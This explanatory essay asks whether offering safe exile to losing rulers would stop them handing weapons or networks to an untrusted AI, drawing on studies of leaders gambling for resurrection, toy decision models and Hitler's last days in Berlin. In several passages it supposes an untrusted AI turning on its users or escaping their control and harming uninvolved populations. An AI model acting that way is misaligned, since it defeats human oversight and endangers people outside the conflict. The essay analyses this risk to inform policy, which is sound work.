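# When a safe personal exit does not stop a desperate leader or state from taking reckless risks with AI

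## What is a safe exit meant to prevent?

A safe exit, or exit guarantee, is a promise that a leader who gives up power will keep their life, their liberty and usually some wealth, most often in exile. It is typically offered to a ruler who is losing a war or facing an uprising, usually for practical reasons rather than out of generosity. A ruler who expects prison or death on leaving office has little reason to leave and may try almost anything to stay. The promise is meant to prevent this by removing that fear.

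Such a ruler might hand weapons or command to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that nobody can vouch for. If desperate leaders are the most likely to do this, a credible offer of exile looks like an easy way to protect everyone else. How much protection it gives depends on what those leaders fear. The theory behind the offer originated in the study of war, not AI.

### Gambling for resurrection

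Gambling for resurrection means taking or prolonging a very risky course because losing would leave the decision-maker no worse off than giving up now. Downs and Rocke (1994) analysed it formally in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, which examines the relation between a head of government and the people who can dismiss him. He knows far more about a foreign conflict than they do. They cannot tell whether a decision was sensible when he made it, so they keep or dismiss him based on how the conflict turned out.

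This rule is useful because an executive who knows he will lose his job if he fails hesitates before starting a foolish war. But it also removes some executives who made the best decision anyone could have made in a hard case. And once a war has gone badly enough, the rule produces the behaviour it was meant to deter. The executive knows that peace on present terms means dismissal, while fighting on will probably mean dismissal but might not, so he continues a war that a well-informed public would end.

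Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, applies the argument to civil wars, where a losing leader often has more to fear than dismissal. His own side may kill or imprison him, and so may the enemy, who will share a country with him after the war. Prorok argues that a leader whom people hold responsible for the war is certain to be punished if he settles on losing terms. If he fights on, he has a small chance of winning and avoiding punishment. Fighting on is therefore better for him however poor the odds, even if he judges them accurately and does not enjoy risk.

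Prorok's main case is Jonas Savimbi, the founder of UNITA, a rebel movement in Angola. Peace agreements in 1991 and 1994 both broke down, which Prorok attributes largely to Savimbi's refusal to go to the capital and take up his place in the government. He expected to be assassinated or imprisoned there. Peace therefore looked about as dangerous to him as defeat, and he kept fighting as his prospects shrank. After his death, his successor, Paulo Lukamba Gato, quickly accepted a settlement that Savimbi had rejected. Gato had been one of the movement's militants, so a milder temperament does not explain the change. In Prorok's view, Gato accepted because he had not started the war and had less to fear from ending it. The comparison is only suggestive, because government troops were advancing when Gato took over, and that alone might have persuaded him.

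It is natural to think that the trouble in Downs and Rocke's account is ignorance, and that a better-informed public would cure it. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that it would not. In their model everybody knows everything relevant. The outcome of a conflict is a number *x* between 0 (total failure) and 1 (total success). Leaders care only about office, which is worth 1 to keep and 0 to lose. Each of *n* supporters backs the leader with a probability *s*(*x*) that rises with the outcome, and the leader survives if more than half of them do. His chance of survival is then approximately

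*u*(*x*) = Φ[√*n* (*s*(*x*) − ½)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Plotted against the outcome, this gives an S-shaped curve: nearly flat where the outcome is bad, steep around the point at which the leader just keeps his majority, and nearly flat again where the outcome is good.

Leaders gamble on the flat stretch at the bottom. Suppose a leader needs an outcome above 0.5 to survive in office, and his war is heading for 0.3. If he settles at 0.3, he will almost certainly lose his job. If he instead adopts a strategy that ends at either 0 or 0.6 with equal odds, the average is still 0.3, but he now has nearly an even chance of keeping his job. Falling from 0.3 to 0 may be a catastrophe for his country, but it leaves him no worse off. The same leader at 0.8 would refuse such a bet, because he has a safe position to lose and very little to gain.

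In the model, his supporters would be better off if they could credibly promise to spare him if he makes peace. But once the bad outcome has happened, they have no reason to keep the promise, and he knows it. If neither better information nor his supporters' goodwill can solve the problem, someone else has to change what happens to him if he loses.

### What exile changes

Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 1 and death or prison at 0. Without an exit, surrender is worth 0 to him and a gamble that succeeds with probability *p* is worth *p*, so he should gamble whenever *p* is above zero, even if it is only one in a hundred. Now suppose a foreign government offers him exile, he believes the offer, and he values life abroad at *e*, between 0 and 1. Surrender is now better than defeat, and he should gamble only if *p* is greater than *e*. If he thinks exile is 40% as good as staying in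 power, he will surrender once his chance of success falls below 40%.

The offer of a safe exit has to lapse if the leader gambles, because otherwise it insures him against losing. Suppose staying in power is worth 1 to him, the exit is worth *e*, and the gamble succeeds with probability *p*. If he can lose and still take the exit, gambling is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*, which is more than *e* for any positive *p* as long as he prefers staying in power to leaving.

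Exile also does not give a ruler back his office, and in Downs and Rocke's version the loss of office is enough to keep a war going, even without the threat of execution. A ruler who cares about little besides power will set *e* close to zero, and the offer will hardly move him. A safe exit protects the rest of his personal stake: his life, liberty, family and money.

Many rulers have found that sufficient. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera, and Idi Amin of Uganda to a villa in Saudi Arabia. Krcmaric, in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls such exile a "golden parachute" that even brutal rulers could once count on. He also finds that rulers who presided over mass atrocities have become much less willing to take it since 1998, when states agreed to create the International Criminal Court and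 the United Kingdom arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile. The three departures show that rulers responsible for serious abuses will sometimes leave, but not what these men would have done with no place to go. Perhaps none of them had a promising gamble available.

### Reckless AI enlistment

An untrusted AI is an AI system whose aims or obedience its users cannot verify. It might do exactly what they want, but they cannot reliably find out before they depend on it. Reckless AI enlistment means giving an untrusted AI real power (weapons, networks, command, freedom to act) to defeat a human rival. An army would be doing this if it let such a system direct its missile forces, as would a government that released one into an enemy's networks with no sure way to recall it. Using the same system to translate intercepted messages for human analysts would not count if it had no power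 to act on them.

A secure government has an obvious reason to refuse to use an AI system it doesn't trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that using the system brings a 30% chance of victory and a 70% chance of ruin, either because the system fails or because it turns on its users. A government with a 90% chance of winning without the system would lower its chances to 30% by using it, while one with a 5% chance would raise them to 30%.

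That second calculation treats ruin by an AI as no worse than ruin by the enemy. A ruler who expects to die in either case may well see it that way. His population probably will not, since most people survive a lost war, and neither will neighbouring countries that are not involved in the war but could suffer if the AI escaped control. Prorok assumes something similar about civil wars, that the public is more cautious than its leaders because it bears most of the casualties and expense. With an untrusted AI, this difference in caution could be much larger. A safe exit would reduce it by making the ruler more cautious, since he would have something of his own to lose.

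Goemans and Fey illustrate their model with Germany's decision in January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, a useful historical parallel. By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders no longer expected to win by ordinary means. Unrestricted submarine attacks on merchant shipping might force Britain to negotiate, but they would also probably bring the United States into the war. The generals and admirals knew this. The day before the decision, Field Marshal Hindenburg summed up a meeting with his colleagues by saying that they expected war with America. When the Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, asked where Germany would be if the admirals were mistaken, the Admiralty asked where he expected to be by autumn if Germany did not use the submarines and exhaustion forced it to beg for peace.

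The Admiralty argued in its reply that nothing else would work, but gave no reason to think that the weapon would. A general staff could use the same argument for an AI that its own engineers distrusted. In April President Wilson asked Congress to declare war.

The parallel is imperfect. Submarines have no aims of their own, and their crews obeyed orders. Germany had already begun unrestricted campaigns in 1915 and 1916, and had called both off when neutral countries protested. Users of an untrusted AI could not be sure of being able to stop it. Germany is also only one case, which Goemans and Fey picked for its importance, and they accept that it cannot replace a test across many wars.

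### Self, cause, group and state

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that a desperate leader fears for himself. He may also fear for a cause, a group or a state, but an exit offer directly addresses only his fear for himself.

Savimbi feared what awaited him in the capital, and an exit offer can address that kind of fear. Exile would have kept him out of his enemies' reach, though he might not have accepted it.

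A leader who fears for a cause is different because he may regard leaving itself as the loss. If leaving would betray what he values, better personal terms will not change his answer. Prorok considers whether such "true believers", rather than frightened leaders, might explain the wars that drag on. She doubts it, partly because a hard-liner such as Gato made peace soon after taking charge. This is a fair argument against conviction as the general explanation, but conviction may still have been decisive for individual leaders. The obvious candidate is Hitler, who stayed in Berlin in 1945 to die there.

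Germany in 1917 better illustrates fear for a group. According to Goemans and Fey, the landed nobility, the industrialists and the officer corps believed that a peace without gains would leave the public with only higher taxes and end in revolution. They stood to lose their privileges and possibly their lives. A comfortable exile for the Emperor would not have protected a Prussian landowner, who would still have had good reason to want the gamble.

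A government may also fear for the state, expecting the country soon to be too weak to protect itself, whoever leads it. Bethmann Hollweg spoke in these terms when he called the submarine campaign a throw of the dice with Germany's existence as the stake. Goemans and Fey doubt that fear of later attack drove the decision, because Germany was willing at the time to restore Belgium on conditions, which would have made Germany harder to defend against France and Britain. On their reading, the ruling class was mainly protecting its own position at home. The evidence they cite supports this, but the motive can be hard to tell from outside, because a ruling class that fears for itself may talk sincerely about the survival of the nation.

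An exit can still indirectly affect these other fears, because it changes who makes the decision. If the fear was the leader's own, his departure removes it, and a successor may settle as Gato did. But a successor who shares the cause will be no more willing to give it up, one from the same threatened group will have the same reasons to gamble, and one who inherits a declining state will see the same forecasts. In these cases, a foreign government could pay for a ruler's retirement and then find his replacement considering the same untrusted AI.

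How well exit guarantees protect against reckless AI enlistment therefore depends on how the danger divides among the four. If most of it comes from leaders who fear for their own lives and liberty, believable offers of exile could remove much of it while demanding little of those who make them. How much of it comes instead from those who fear for a cause, a group or a state?

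## When does a safe exit change a leader's decision?

A safe exit can change a leader's decision only if concern for his own fate influences it. Political scientists have mostly studied this by asking what happens to leaders after they lose power and whether those with more to fear behave differently. Their results strongly suggest that personal fate matters, but are much less useful for judging whether a particular offer would have stopped a particular gamble.

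### How leaders lose office

Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, compiled records of 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. He separated regular exits, such as electoral defeat, term limits and voluntary retirement, from irregular ones, such as coups, revolts and removal by a foreign army. He then recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader in the year after leaving office. He stopped at one year so that, as far as possible, any punishment would reflect the leader's conduct in office rather than afterwards.

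Of the 1,298 leaders who left office in a regular way and whose fate could be traced, 92% retired safely, compared with 20% of the 473 who left in an irregular way. Of those 473, another 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% lost their lives.

Goemans counts exile as a punishment, which is reasonable, since most rulers would rather stay at home. For judging exit offers, it is more useful to count only prison and death. In his data, 188 of the 473 irregularly removed leaders (40%) went to prison or died, compared with 33 of the 1,298 others (about 2.5%). A ruler who expects a coup therefore has good reason to fear for his life and liberty, although his chances of keeping both are better than even. Those chances would presumably be worse if he had nowhere to go, because many of the 192 leaders who went abroad must have done so to escape prison or death.

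Losing a war makes this kind of removal more likely. Goemans's statistical model estimates separately how each circumstance affects the risk of a regular and of an irregular exit. Defeat in war sharply increased the risk of an irregular exit but had no clear effect on the risk of a regular one. The table gives his estimates for leaders who had themselves come to power irregularly.

| Type of government | Risk of irregular removal within a year, at peace | Same risk after starting and losing a war |
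|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 3% | 9% |
| Presidential democracy | 6% | 15% |
| Autocracy | 9% | 24% |
| Mixed regime (part democratic, part autocratic) | 15% | 37% |
| Regime in transition | 16% | 40% |

Goemans thinks these findings refute Downs and Rocke's assumption that a leader on his way out is no worse off if he also loses a war. A president who is about to lose an election can expect a quiet retirement. If he starts a war to save himself and loses it, he may face exile, prison or death. Regular politics in effect already gives him a safe exit, so he has a strong reason not to risk it. The objection is weaker for a ruler who is already losing a war, because he faces much of the added danger before he decides whether to fight on.

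It also has less force for rulers who already expected a coup. In Goemans's data, leaders who started an international conflict had a lower risk of irregular removal, perhaps because the officers most likely to overthrow them were busy at the front. Even losing a conflict that stopped short of war raised the risk by only three or four percentage points in mixed and transitional regimes. Goemans concludes that starting a conflict may be rational for a frightened ruler, as long as he can avoid losing a full-scale war.

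Idi Amin's attack on Tanzania in 1978 is one of his examples. Amin had been purging his inner circle, parts of the Ugandan army had mutinied, and he sent soldiers across the border in pursuit of the survivors. Observers at the time agreed that he invaded mainly to deal with the threat from his own forces. The war went badly, and in 1979 he left for the comfortable exile described earlier. He took the gamble even though a refuge existed. The refuge may even have made the gamble less dangerous for him, since it was still open to him after he attacked, but nobody can say whether he was counting on a refuge when he invaded.

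### Bargaining under threat of punishment

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, built a formal model on this kind of evidence. In the model, leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace if the outcome of a war has little effect on their hold on office. They are also more willing if losing office would not hurt them much. Democratic leaders' tenure depends comparatively little on how a war ends, and they usually live comfortably after leaving office. Debs and Goemans offer this as an explanation of why democracies rarely fight one another, and they report that the model also correctly predicts which kinds of non-democratic government become involved in wars.

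A safe exit makes losing office less harmful to a leader but does not make it less likely. If the model is right, exile offers would bring dictators' willingness to compromise somewhat closer to that of democratic leaders, but some difference would remain.

The premise about tenure is open to dispute. *War outcomes and leader tenure*, an article in *World Politics*, reports that some scholars find democratic leaders' hold on office to be the most sensitive to the results of war, while others find that autocrats' hold is. The article suggests that both groups have neglected whether people blame the leader for entering the war.

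Blame does seem to matter. Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, finds that leaders whom the public can credibly link to the decision to enter a war between states are significantly more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win it. Prorok (2015), in *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes*, reports a similar result for civil wars. She counts a leader as responsible if he was in power when the war began, or if he has political or family ties to the person who was. Her *Replication Data* cover every rebel and government leader in the civil conflicts under way between 1980 and 2011.

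When a war went badly, the leaders responsible for it were between 65% and 96% more likely than other leaders to be punished. They were also 69% less likely to make concessions to end the war, and 315% more likely (a little over four times as likely) to finish with either a major victory or total defeat. Results at both extremes are what one would expect from leaders who gambled rather than accept a poor but certain outcome. Leaders who were merely stubborn might instead have dragged the war out to a stalemate.

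Another possible explanation for these numbers is that leaders who start wars care more about what the war is for. Such leaders would concede less and fight longer even if no one threatened them, and their wars would also tend to end in triumph or disaster. Their higher risk of punishment is consistent with fear driving them but does not prove it. Including political heirs and relatives in the definition does little to separate the two explanations, because heirs often share their predecessors' convictions as well as the blame.

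Prorok also defines punishment broadly, counting loss of power as well as exile, imprisonment and death, so the incentive she measures is broader than what an exit offer can address. Some of the leaders she counts as responsible for a war may have fought on mainly to keep power. She advises mediators to settle the political issues and the leader's personal security together, and she expects the best opportunities to come after someone without responsibility for the war takes over. She points to Colombia, where talks between the government and the FARC rebels began in 2012, shortly after two such leaders had come to power. The two sides signed a peace agreement in 2016, the year after she wrote this.

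### What happened when exile became less safe

Krcmaric set out to test, roughly, whether making exile more dangerous affects how many leaders choose it. It would have no effect if leaders ignored their own future. Pinochet's arrest made exile riskier for rulers who had committed atrocities but hardly at all for others, who still had little to fear from foreign courts. If leaders care about their own safety, only those who had committed atrocities should have become more reluctant to leave.

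Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, found that leaders responsible for atrocities and other leaders went into exile at almost identical rates before Pinochet's arrest, but that more recently those responsible for atrocities have been about six times less likely to do so. His conference draft, *The Price of Justice* (Krcmaric 2014), gives a slightly higher estimate of seven times and describes the design in more detail. He took every leader in every year from 1960 to 2010 and recorded whether the leader went into exile that year. He classed a leader as culpable once the state's agents had deliberately killed at least 1,000 non-combatants from a particular group in a sustained campaign during his rule. He then compared culpable leaders with the rest before and after the arrest, controlling for the intensity of any civil war, attempts at revolution, closeness to Western governments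 and whether the country was a democracy.

Something else that changed at about the same time may explain the result. The Cold War had ended, for example, and some dictators had lost the support of powerful patrons. Krcmaric therefore repeated the comparison using only 1989 to 1997 as the earlier period. He still found no difference between the groups before the arrest, although a real difference might have been missed in so short a period. He also looked for the sharpest break in the exile rate of culpable leaders, using a method that doesn't require choosing a date in advance, and found it at 1997, the last year before the arrest.

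The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Leaders rarely go into exile in any given year, so a few departures can change the estimate considerably. The draft gives a coefficient of −2.1 for culpable leaders after 1998, with a standard error of 0.85. In odds, the 95% range runs from a reduction of about a third to a more than fortyfold reduction, so "six times" is best understood as the middle of a very wide range.

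A second result in the draft bears more directly on gambling. After 1998, civil conflicts lasted longer if the government's leader was culpable, while before 1998 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. At any given moment after 1998, a conflict under a culpable leader was an estimated half as likely to end as one under a leader with a cleaner record. The estimate comes from only 94 pairings of a government with a rebel group, but the pattern is what one would expect if leaders who could no longer retire safely had begun to fight on instead.

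A ruler might doubt a promise of refuge because of what happened to Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia. He gave up power in 2003 and moved to Nigeria, whose president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had publicly said he would not hand Taylor over to an international court. Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the deal, then pressed Nigeria to hand him over. President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria gave Taylor up. Nigeria did so in 2006, and Taylor later received a fifty-year sentence.

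Krcmaric concludes from this that foreign pressure seldom moves a ruler in office, because he has an army and is fighting for his life. A host government gains almost nothing from sheltering a former ruler, so even modest pressure may be enough to make it stop. Foreign governments cannot easily solve this problem by promising to leave the ruler alone, because they can change their minds once he has given up power. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides today fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

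Krcmaric's result should not be read as a rule about everyone who has reason to fear a court. In *The Narrowing Path*, Kim (2024) traced where and when rebel leaders went into exile between 1989 and 2017. Those implicated in serious abuses became more likely to seek exile as their home government became more exposed to international justice, while the number of countries open to them shrank. The threat of prosecution can therefore lead a person to leave as well as to stay. This may be because a president under threat of arrest is safest in power, while a rebel may be in most danger at home.

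### What the records leave out

These studies support the claim that leaders consider what will happen to them. They cannot show how often a good offer would work, because they record cases where leaders went into exile but seldom the offers that leaders refused.

Suppose a hundred rulers lost wars and ten of them went into exile abroad. Offering exile would look extremely effective if only those ten had received a believable offer, but nearly useless if all hundred had. The fall in exiles after 1998 is ambiguous for the same reason. Rulers with bad records may have turned down more offers, or governments may have made fewer, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. Krcmaric mentions that several states offered Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, refuge in 2011 and that he refused. Krcmaric's explanation is that no host could credibly protect him. This is plausible, but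 Gaddafi would also have refused if he was unwilling to leave under any conditions.

Motives are equally hard to see. Krcmaric acknowledges that leaders' beliefs about punishment are not directly observable, and he infers them from what had recently happened to other leaders. Goemans and Prorok infer them from the risks a leader faced. These inferences are reasonable, but they would count a ruler who feared mainly for his officers or relatives as one who feared for himself, because a coup that threatens him usually threatens them too.

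Timing is also a problem. In 2018, Krcmaric described Bashar al-Assad of Syria as one of the rulers clinging to power despite the obvious risks. Assad fled to Russia in December 2024. A data set like these would record one exile in 2024, but not what he might have accepted, or was prepared to risk, in the thirteen years after the uprising against him began. A data set can also miss what happens after a leader leaves. Goemans looks only at the first year after departure, so by that standard Taylor was an exile, even though he was later imprisoned.

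None of the studies observes gambles directly. Prorok infers them from refusals to concede and extreme outcomes, and Krcmaric from the length of civil wars. All of these gambles, such as another offensive or another year of guerrilla war, relied on people rather than AI. Whether a leader would treat using an untrusted AI as just another such gamble depends partly on how he weighs risks to other people, which the data were not designed to measure.

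### A model of the decision

A small model can illustrate how concern for a group changes the effect of an exit offer. Its numbers are invented for this purpose and are not based on data.

Suppose a leader is losing a war. He values victory at *V* = 100, safe exile at 0 and death at −*P*, where *P* = 100. He also cares about a group, which might be his officers, his community or his whole nation. If his side surrenders or loses, the group suffers, which he counts as a loss of *G*. He could gamble, for instance by giving an untrusted AI control of his remaining weapons, and he would win with probability *p*. Once he gambles, he can no longer accept the offer of exile.

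Without an exit, surrender means death for him and loss for the group, so it is worth −*P* − *G*. The gamble is worth

*pV* − (1 − *p*)(*P* + *G*).

The gamble is better by *p*(*V* + *P* + *G*), so any chance above zero still favours gambling when a group is added.

With an exit, surrender costs him nothing personally and is worth −*G*. He will leave only if this is more than the gamble is worth, which gives

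*G* < ((1 − *p*)*P* − *pV*) / *p*.

The numerator is the leader's expected personal loss from gambling instead of going into exile. It is divided by *p*, the chance that the gamble spares the group its loss, because the smaller that chance is, the more he has to care about the group before the gamble is worth risking his life.

At *p* = 0.1 the limit is (90 − 10)/0.1 = 800, so he will leave unless the group's loss matters to him more than eight times as much as his own death. Some people feel this way about their country or their children, but an ordinary frightened ruler probably does not, and the exit should work on him. At *p* = 0.3 the limit is (70 − 30)/0.3, or about 133, so he will gamble if the group's loss matters to him more than about 1.33 times as much as his own death. At *p* = 0.5 the limit is zero, and he will gamble even if he cares about nobody else.

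A more capable AI would therefore make exit offers weaker. If a better system raises a losing side's chance from one in ten to three in ten, the collective loss needed to make the leader reject the offer falls from 800 to 133, even if he cares about his people and fears death exactly as much as before. The calculation depends on the chance as he sees it, so a system that he merely believes to be more capable would have the same effect on his choice.

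An unreliable host also weakens the offer. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 40% chance that the host will eventually give him up, as Nigeria gave up Taylor, and that this would be as bad for him as death. Leaving then means an average loss of 40. The limit falls from 800 to 400 at *p* = 0.1, and from 133 to zero at *p* = 0.3. The same doubts about a host that make an offer less attractive to a ruler with a poor chance of winning can make it worthless to one with a somewhat better chance.

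The result depends heavily on the model's assumption that the group suffers as much from surrender as from defeat. If the leader's departure would spare the group some of its loss, concern for the group becomes a reason to go. At *p* = 0.1, the gamble gives the group a 10% chance of escaping entirely, so a settlement certain to spare it 10% of its loss would be worth just as much to him on the group's behalf. His concern for the group, however strong, would then favor neither option, and he would be weighing only exile against a 90% chance of death. At *p* = 0.3, the settlement would have to spare the group 30% of its loss to have the same effect.

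Other assumptions are less realistic. The leader here decides alone, can put a number on his chances, and finds exile tolerable. A leader who thought fleeing disgraceful might prefer death to exile, and would then refuse to leave even if *G* were zero.

### When concern for others is a restraint

So far, caring about other people has only made the leader more dangerous, because the gamble could save the group and could not make things worse for it. But an untrusted AI that escaped its users' control could leave the group far worse off than an ordinary defeat would.

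Suppose that the gamble carries a probability *r* = 0.1 of such a disaster, and that the disaster weighs *C* = 500 with the leader over and above an ordinary defeat. Let *p* still be the chance of winning with no disaster, so that the disaster is one of the ways of losing. The gamble now costs him an extra *rC*, or 50, on average. He will leave if

*G* < ((1 − *p*)*P* − *pV* + *rC*) / *p*.

At *p* = 0.3 the limit rises from 133 to (70 − 30 + 50)/0.3 = 300, so the exit can now change the decision of a leader who cares about his group's loss more than twice as much as the old limit allowed. The table compares the limits at several values of *p*.

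| Chance that the gamble wins | Largest *G* at which he leaves: safe host, no AI disaster | Host may give him up (40%), no AI disaster | Safe host, 10% chance of AI disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 800 | 400 | 1,300 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 100 | 550 |
| 0.3 | 133 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 50 | never leaves | 175 |
| 0.5 | 0 | never leaves | 100 |

The possibility of disaster can hold a leader back even when he has no exit. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of winning, expects to die if he surrenders, and has no particular fear of what surrender would do to his group, so *G* is zero. Surrender is worth −100 to him, while gambling is worth 10 − 90 − 50, or −130. He would rather die than risk unleashing the system on everyone else. This is an exception to the earlier rule that any chance of winning favours a gamble, and it comes entirely from his concern for others.

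The gamble has probability *p* of preventing the loss *G* that surrender would bring to the group, so its expected benefit is *pG*. It also has probability *r* of causing a disaster that adds harm *C*, so its expected extra harm is *rC*. Caring more about the group makes a leader more inclined to gamble if *pG* is larger, and less inclined if *rC* is larger. With *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1, the disaster must add more than three times the harm of the original loss before concern for the group favors caution. Hardly any sane leader would risk an uncontrollable AI to avoid an ordinary defeat that meant a change of government and some lost territory, because the disaster would easily exceed that threshold.

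This condition cannot be met if the leader believes that defeat already means total loss. If he expects the enemy to exterminate his people, or thinks the nation will not exist in any meaningful sense after it surrenders, an AI disaster takes nothing further from the group he cares about. Unless he also cares about people outside it, *C* is then zero, and at *p* = 0.3 the limit drops back from 300 to 133. The same belief makes *G* very large, so it is likely to be far above either figure. Whether he holds this belief because he has good intelligence about a genocidal enemy, or because he cannot imagine his country without himself or his cause in charge, the risk to his own people no longer gives him a reason to hold back.

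## Why did Hitler refuse to leave Berlin?

Adolf Hitler is the usual example of a ruler whom no safe exit could have tempted. Between 22 April 1945 and his suicide on 30 April, people close to him repeatedly urged him to leave Berlin, and he refused every time. He probably refused on principle, because he saw leaving itself as a betrayal, but the case is less clear than it looks because nobody ever offered him a safe exit.

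### The last nine days

The Soviet army began its final offensive towards Berlin on 16 April. Six days later, Hitler learned at a briefing that a counter-attack he had ordered had not happened. According to *Adolf Hitler commits suicide*, he raged at his senior officers for about half an hour, then admitted he thought the war was lost and said he would kill himself when the enemy was close. The historian Ian Kershaw told Rees, in *Hitler in April 1945*, that Hitler's immediate entourage had never heard him say this before.

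In TIME's *GERMANY*, published in May 1945, Gerhard Herrgesell, a stenographer who was in the room, described the argument that followed. Hitler said ten or twenty times that he would die in Berlin. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, and Martin Bormann, who ran the Nazi party for Hitler, objected sharply that he had always promised to fight to the last piece of German soil. In another version of Herrgesell's story, United Press Association's *Hitler Adamant*, they urged him to go to southern Germany or Norway. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, telephoned to say that the British cabinet had split, but this did not impress Hitler. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, proposed giving up the western front and fighting only the Soviets, which Hitler called capitulation to the west.

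General Alfred Jodl mentioned two armies that might still change the situation around Berlin. According to Herrgesell's account in TIME, Hitler shrugged and told the others to do whatever they wanted. He also said that Hermann Göring would succeed him and negotiate, though Herrgesell could not tell whether this was an order or a prediction.

These men all wanted Hitler to carry on the war from somewhere else, not to retire. When he refused to leave, he turned down another gamble as well as an escape.

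His mood changed again within a day or so. General Helmuth Weidling, whom he soon put in charge of Berlin's defence, heard him explain a plan for four forces to converge on the city and relieve it. According to Weidling's statement, translated in All World Wars' *About Hitler Fate and his Role in the Last Fight for Berlin*, Hitler said on 27 April that he was staying because the war would be lost if Berlin fell. The next day Weidling proposed a breakout in three waves, with Hitler in the third. Hitler asked whether he was supposed to wander about or wait for his end in a peasant's hut, and said he would do better to stay.

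In the early hours of 29 April, Hitler signed a political testament and a private will. In the testament, he expelled Göring and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, from the party, named Grand Admiral Karl Dönitz as head of state, and told the Germans to fight on. In the private will, which Bradsher discusses in *Hitler's Final Words*, he said he preferred death to the disgrace of resigning or surrendering.

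That evening Johann Rattenhuber, the head of his bodyguard, told Hitler there was still a chance to get out. According to Bradsher's *Hunting Hitler Part II*, Hitler asked what for, since everything was ruined and fleeing meant falling into Russian hands. On 30 April his pilot, Hans Baur, again offered to fly him to Argentina, Japan, Japanese-held Manchuria or friendly Arabs. According to Bradsher's *Hunting Hitler Part IV*, Hitler replied that if he went to Berchtesgaden, his mountain residence in Bavaria, or joined Dönitz in the north, he would be in the same situation within two weeks. Goebbels and his wife also pleaded with him to go. Hitler killed himself shortly before four o'clock that afternoon.

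### How reliable are the witnesses?

Most accounts of these conversations come from people who gave them as prisoners or years later. Herrgesell is among the best witnesses, because he had taken notes for a living and spoke to reporters within a month. But he left Berlin on the night of 22 April and knew nothing about what came after. He guessed that Hitler had gone out looking for death and that artillery fire might have killed him. His account of the conference also differs from the usual story, because he remembered Hitler as generally composed.

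Rattenhuber gave his account in Moscow on 20 May 1945. *Hitler's death* (Vinogradov, Pogoniĭ and Teptsov, 2005) explains that Soviet counter-intelligence officers questioned such prisoners in German and translated the answers into Russian, so Hitler's words to him reach English readers through at least two translations. Rattenhuber also had a reason to insist that Hitler had refused to flee, whether or not it was true, because the Soviets were unsure that Hitler was dead. *Hunting Hitler Part VII* (Bradsher, 2015) describes Soviet officers disagreeing about this at the end of May, although they had dental evidence from a body. On 26 May, Stalin told an American envoy that he thought Hitler was in hiding and might have reached Japan by submarine.

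Some of the witnesses contradict one another. According to El Cronista, Rattenhuber claimed that Hitler's valet, Heinz Linge, shot Hitler after Hitler took poison, but Linge denied it. Bradsher writes that Weidling suggested on the evening of 29 April that Hitler join the breakout, and that Hitler refused. Weidling's own statement places that exchange on 28 April and includes no mention on the 29th of where Hitler would go. Weidling wrote the statement in Soviet captivity and had every reason to present himself as more rational than the others.

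Honest witnesses could also be mistaken. In *Witness to Barbarism*, a stenographer named Reynitz says that Hitler's chauffeur, Erich Kempka, was not clever enough to invent his story. Reynitz was therefore sure that Bormann had died when a tank blew up beside him, as Kempka said. But Bormann survived the explosion and died elsewhere in Berlin that night.

The exact wording of Baur's conversation is the hardest to rely on. Bradsher takes it from a biography published in 2000 and another book on the bunker, and Baur had spent ten years in Soviet captivity before he could publish anything. The offer has some further support, because Ynetnews' *Newly revealed archive documents show Hitler's final days* reports that Baur said he had a fuelled plane ready.

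More than one witness reported that Hitler refused to leave. Herrgesell described the refusal to American reporters while Rattenhuber was a prisoner in Moscow, and Hitler's secretaries later gave similar accounts to American interrogators. The two documents of 29 April also show that he had decided to die in Berlin. His reasons are less certain, because the evidence for them depends on exact words and the documents were written for posterity.

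### Four explanations

Kershaw emphasises Hitler's vow that there would be no repeat of 1918. That November, Germany had signed an armistice while its armies were still on foreign soil, and nationalists later claimed that politicians at home had stabbed the army in the back. Hitler built much of his career on this story. Germany's wartime emperor, Wilhelm II, had gone into exile in the Netherlands, where the government refused to hand him over, and he lived there comfortably until 1941. Given his view of 1918, Hitler probably saw Wilhelm's safe exit as an example to avoid.

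The vow explains Hitler's refusal to surrender better than his refusal to leave Berlin, since Keitel and Bormann appealed to the same vow when they told him to go south and keep fighting. His decision to stay also has to be explained by a belief about how a leader should meet defeat. He expressed such a belief in February 1943, when he learned that the Soviets had taken Field Marshal Paulus alive at Stalingrad. He complained that one weakling had cancelled out the heroism of so many soldiers, and said that the individual must die anyway while the nation lives on. He was not then choosing between death and exile himself, so the remark is good evidence that he held this view before he had to decide whether to stay in Berlin.

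A second explanation is that Hitler had come to think a defeated Germany deserved no future. This fits his question to Rattenhuber, and it would have removed one reason to survive, since he would have had nothing left to lead. But it doesn't explain why he would want to die with the country. A ruler who had stopped caring about his people might just as easily have left them and saved himself.

Fear of capture, the most ordinary motive, appears in almost every account of the last two days. Hitler told his staff that he did not want the Russians to exhibit his body in Moscow, and he ordered them to burn it. According to his secretaries, he said he knew from Mussolini's example how the enemy would treat him. News of Mussolini's execution had reached the bunker at about half past ten on 29 April. Bradsher points out that Hitler had already decided by then to have his body burned, so the news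 can only have strengthened an existing fear.

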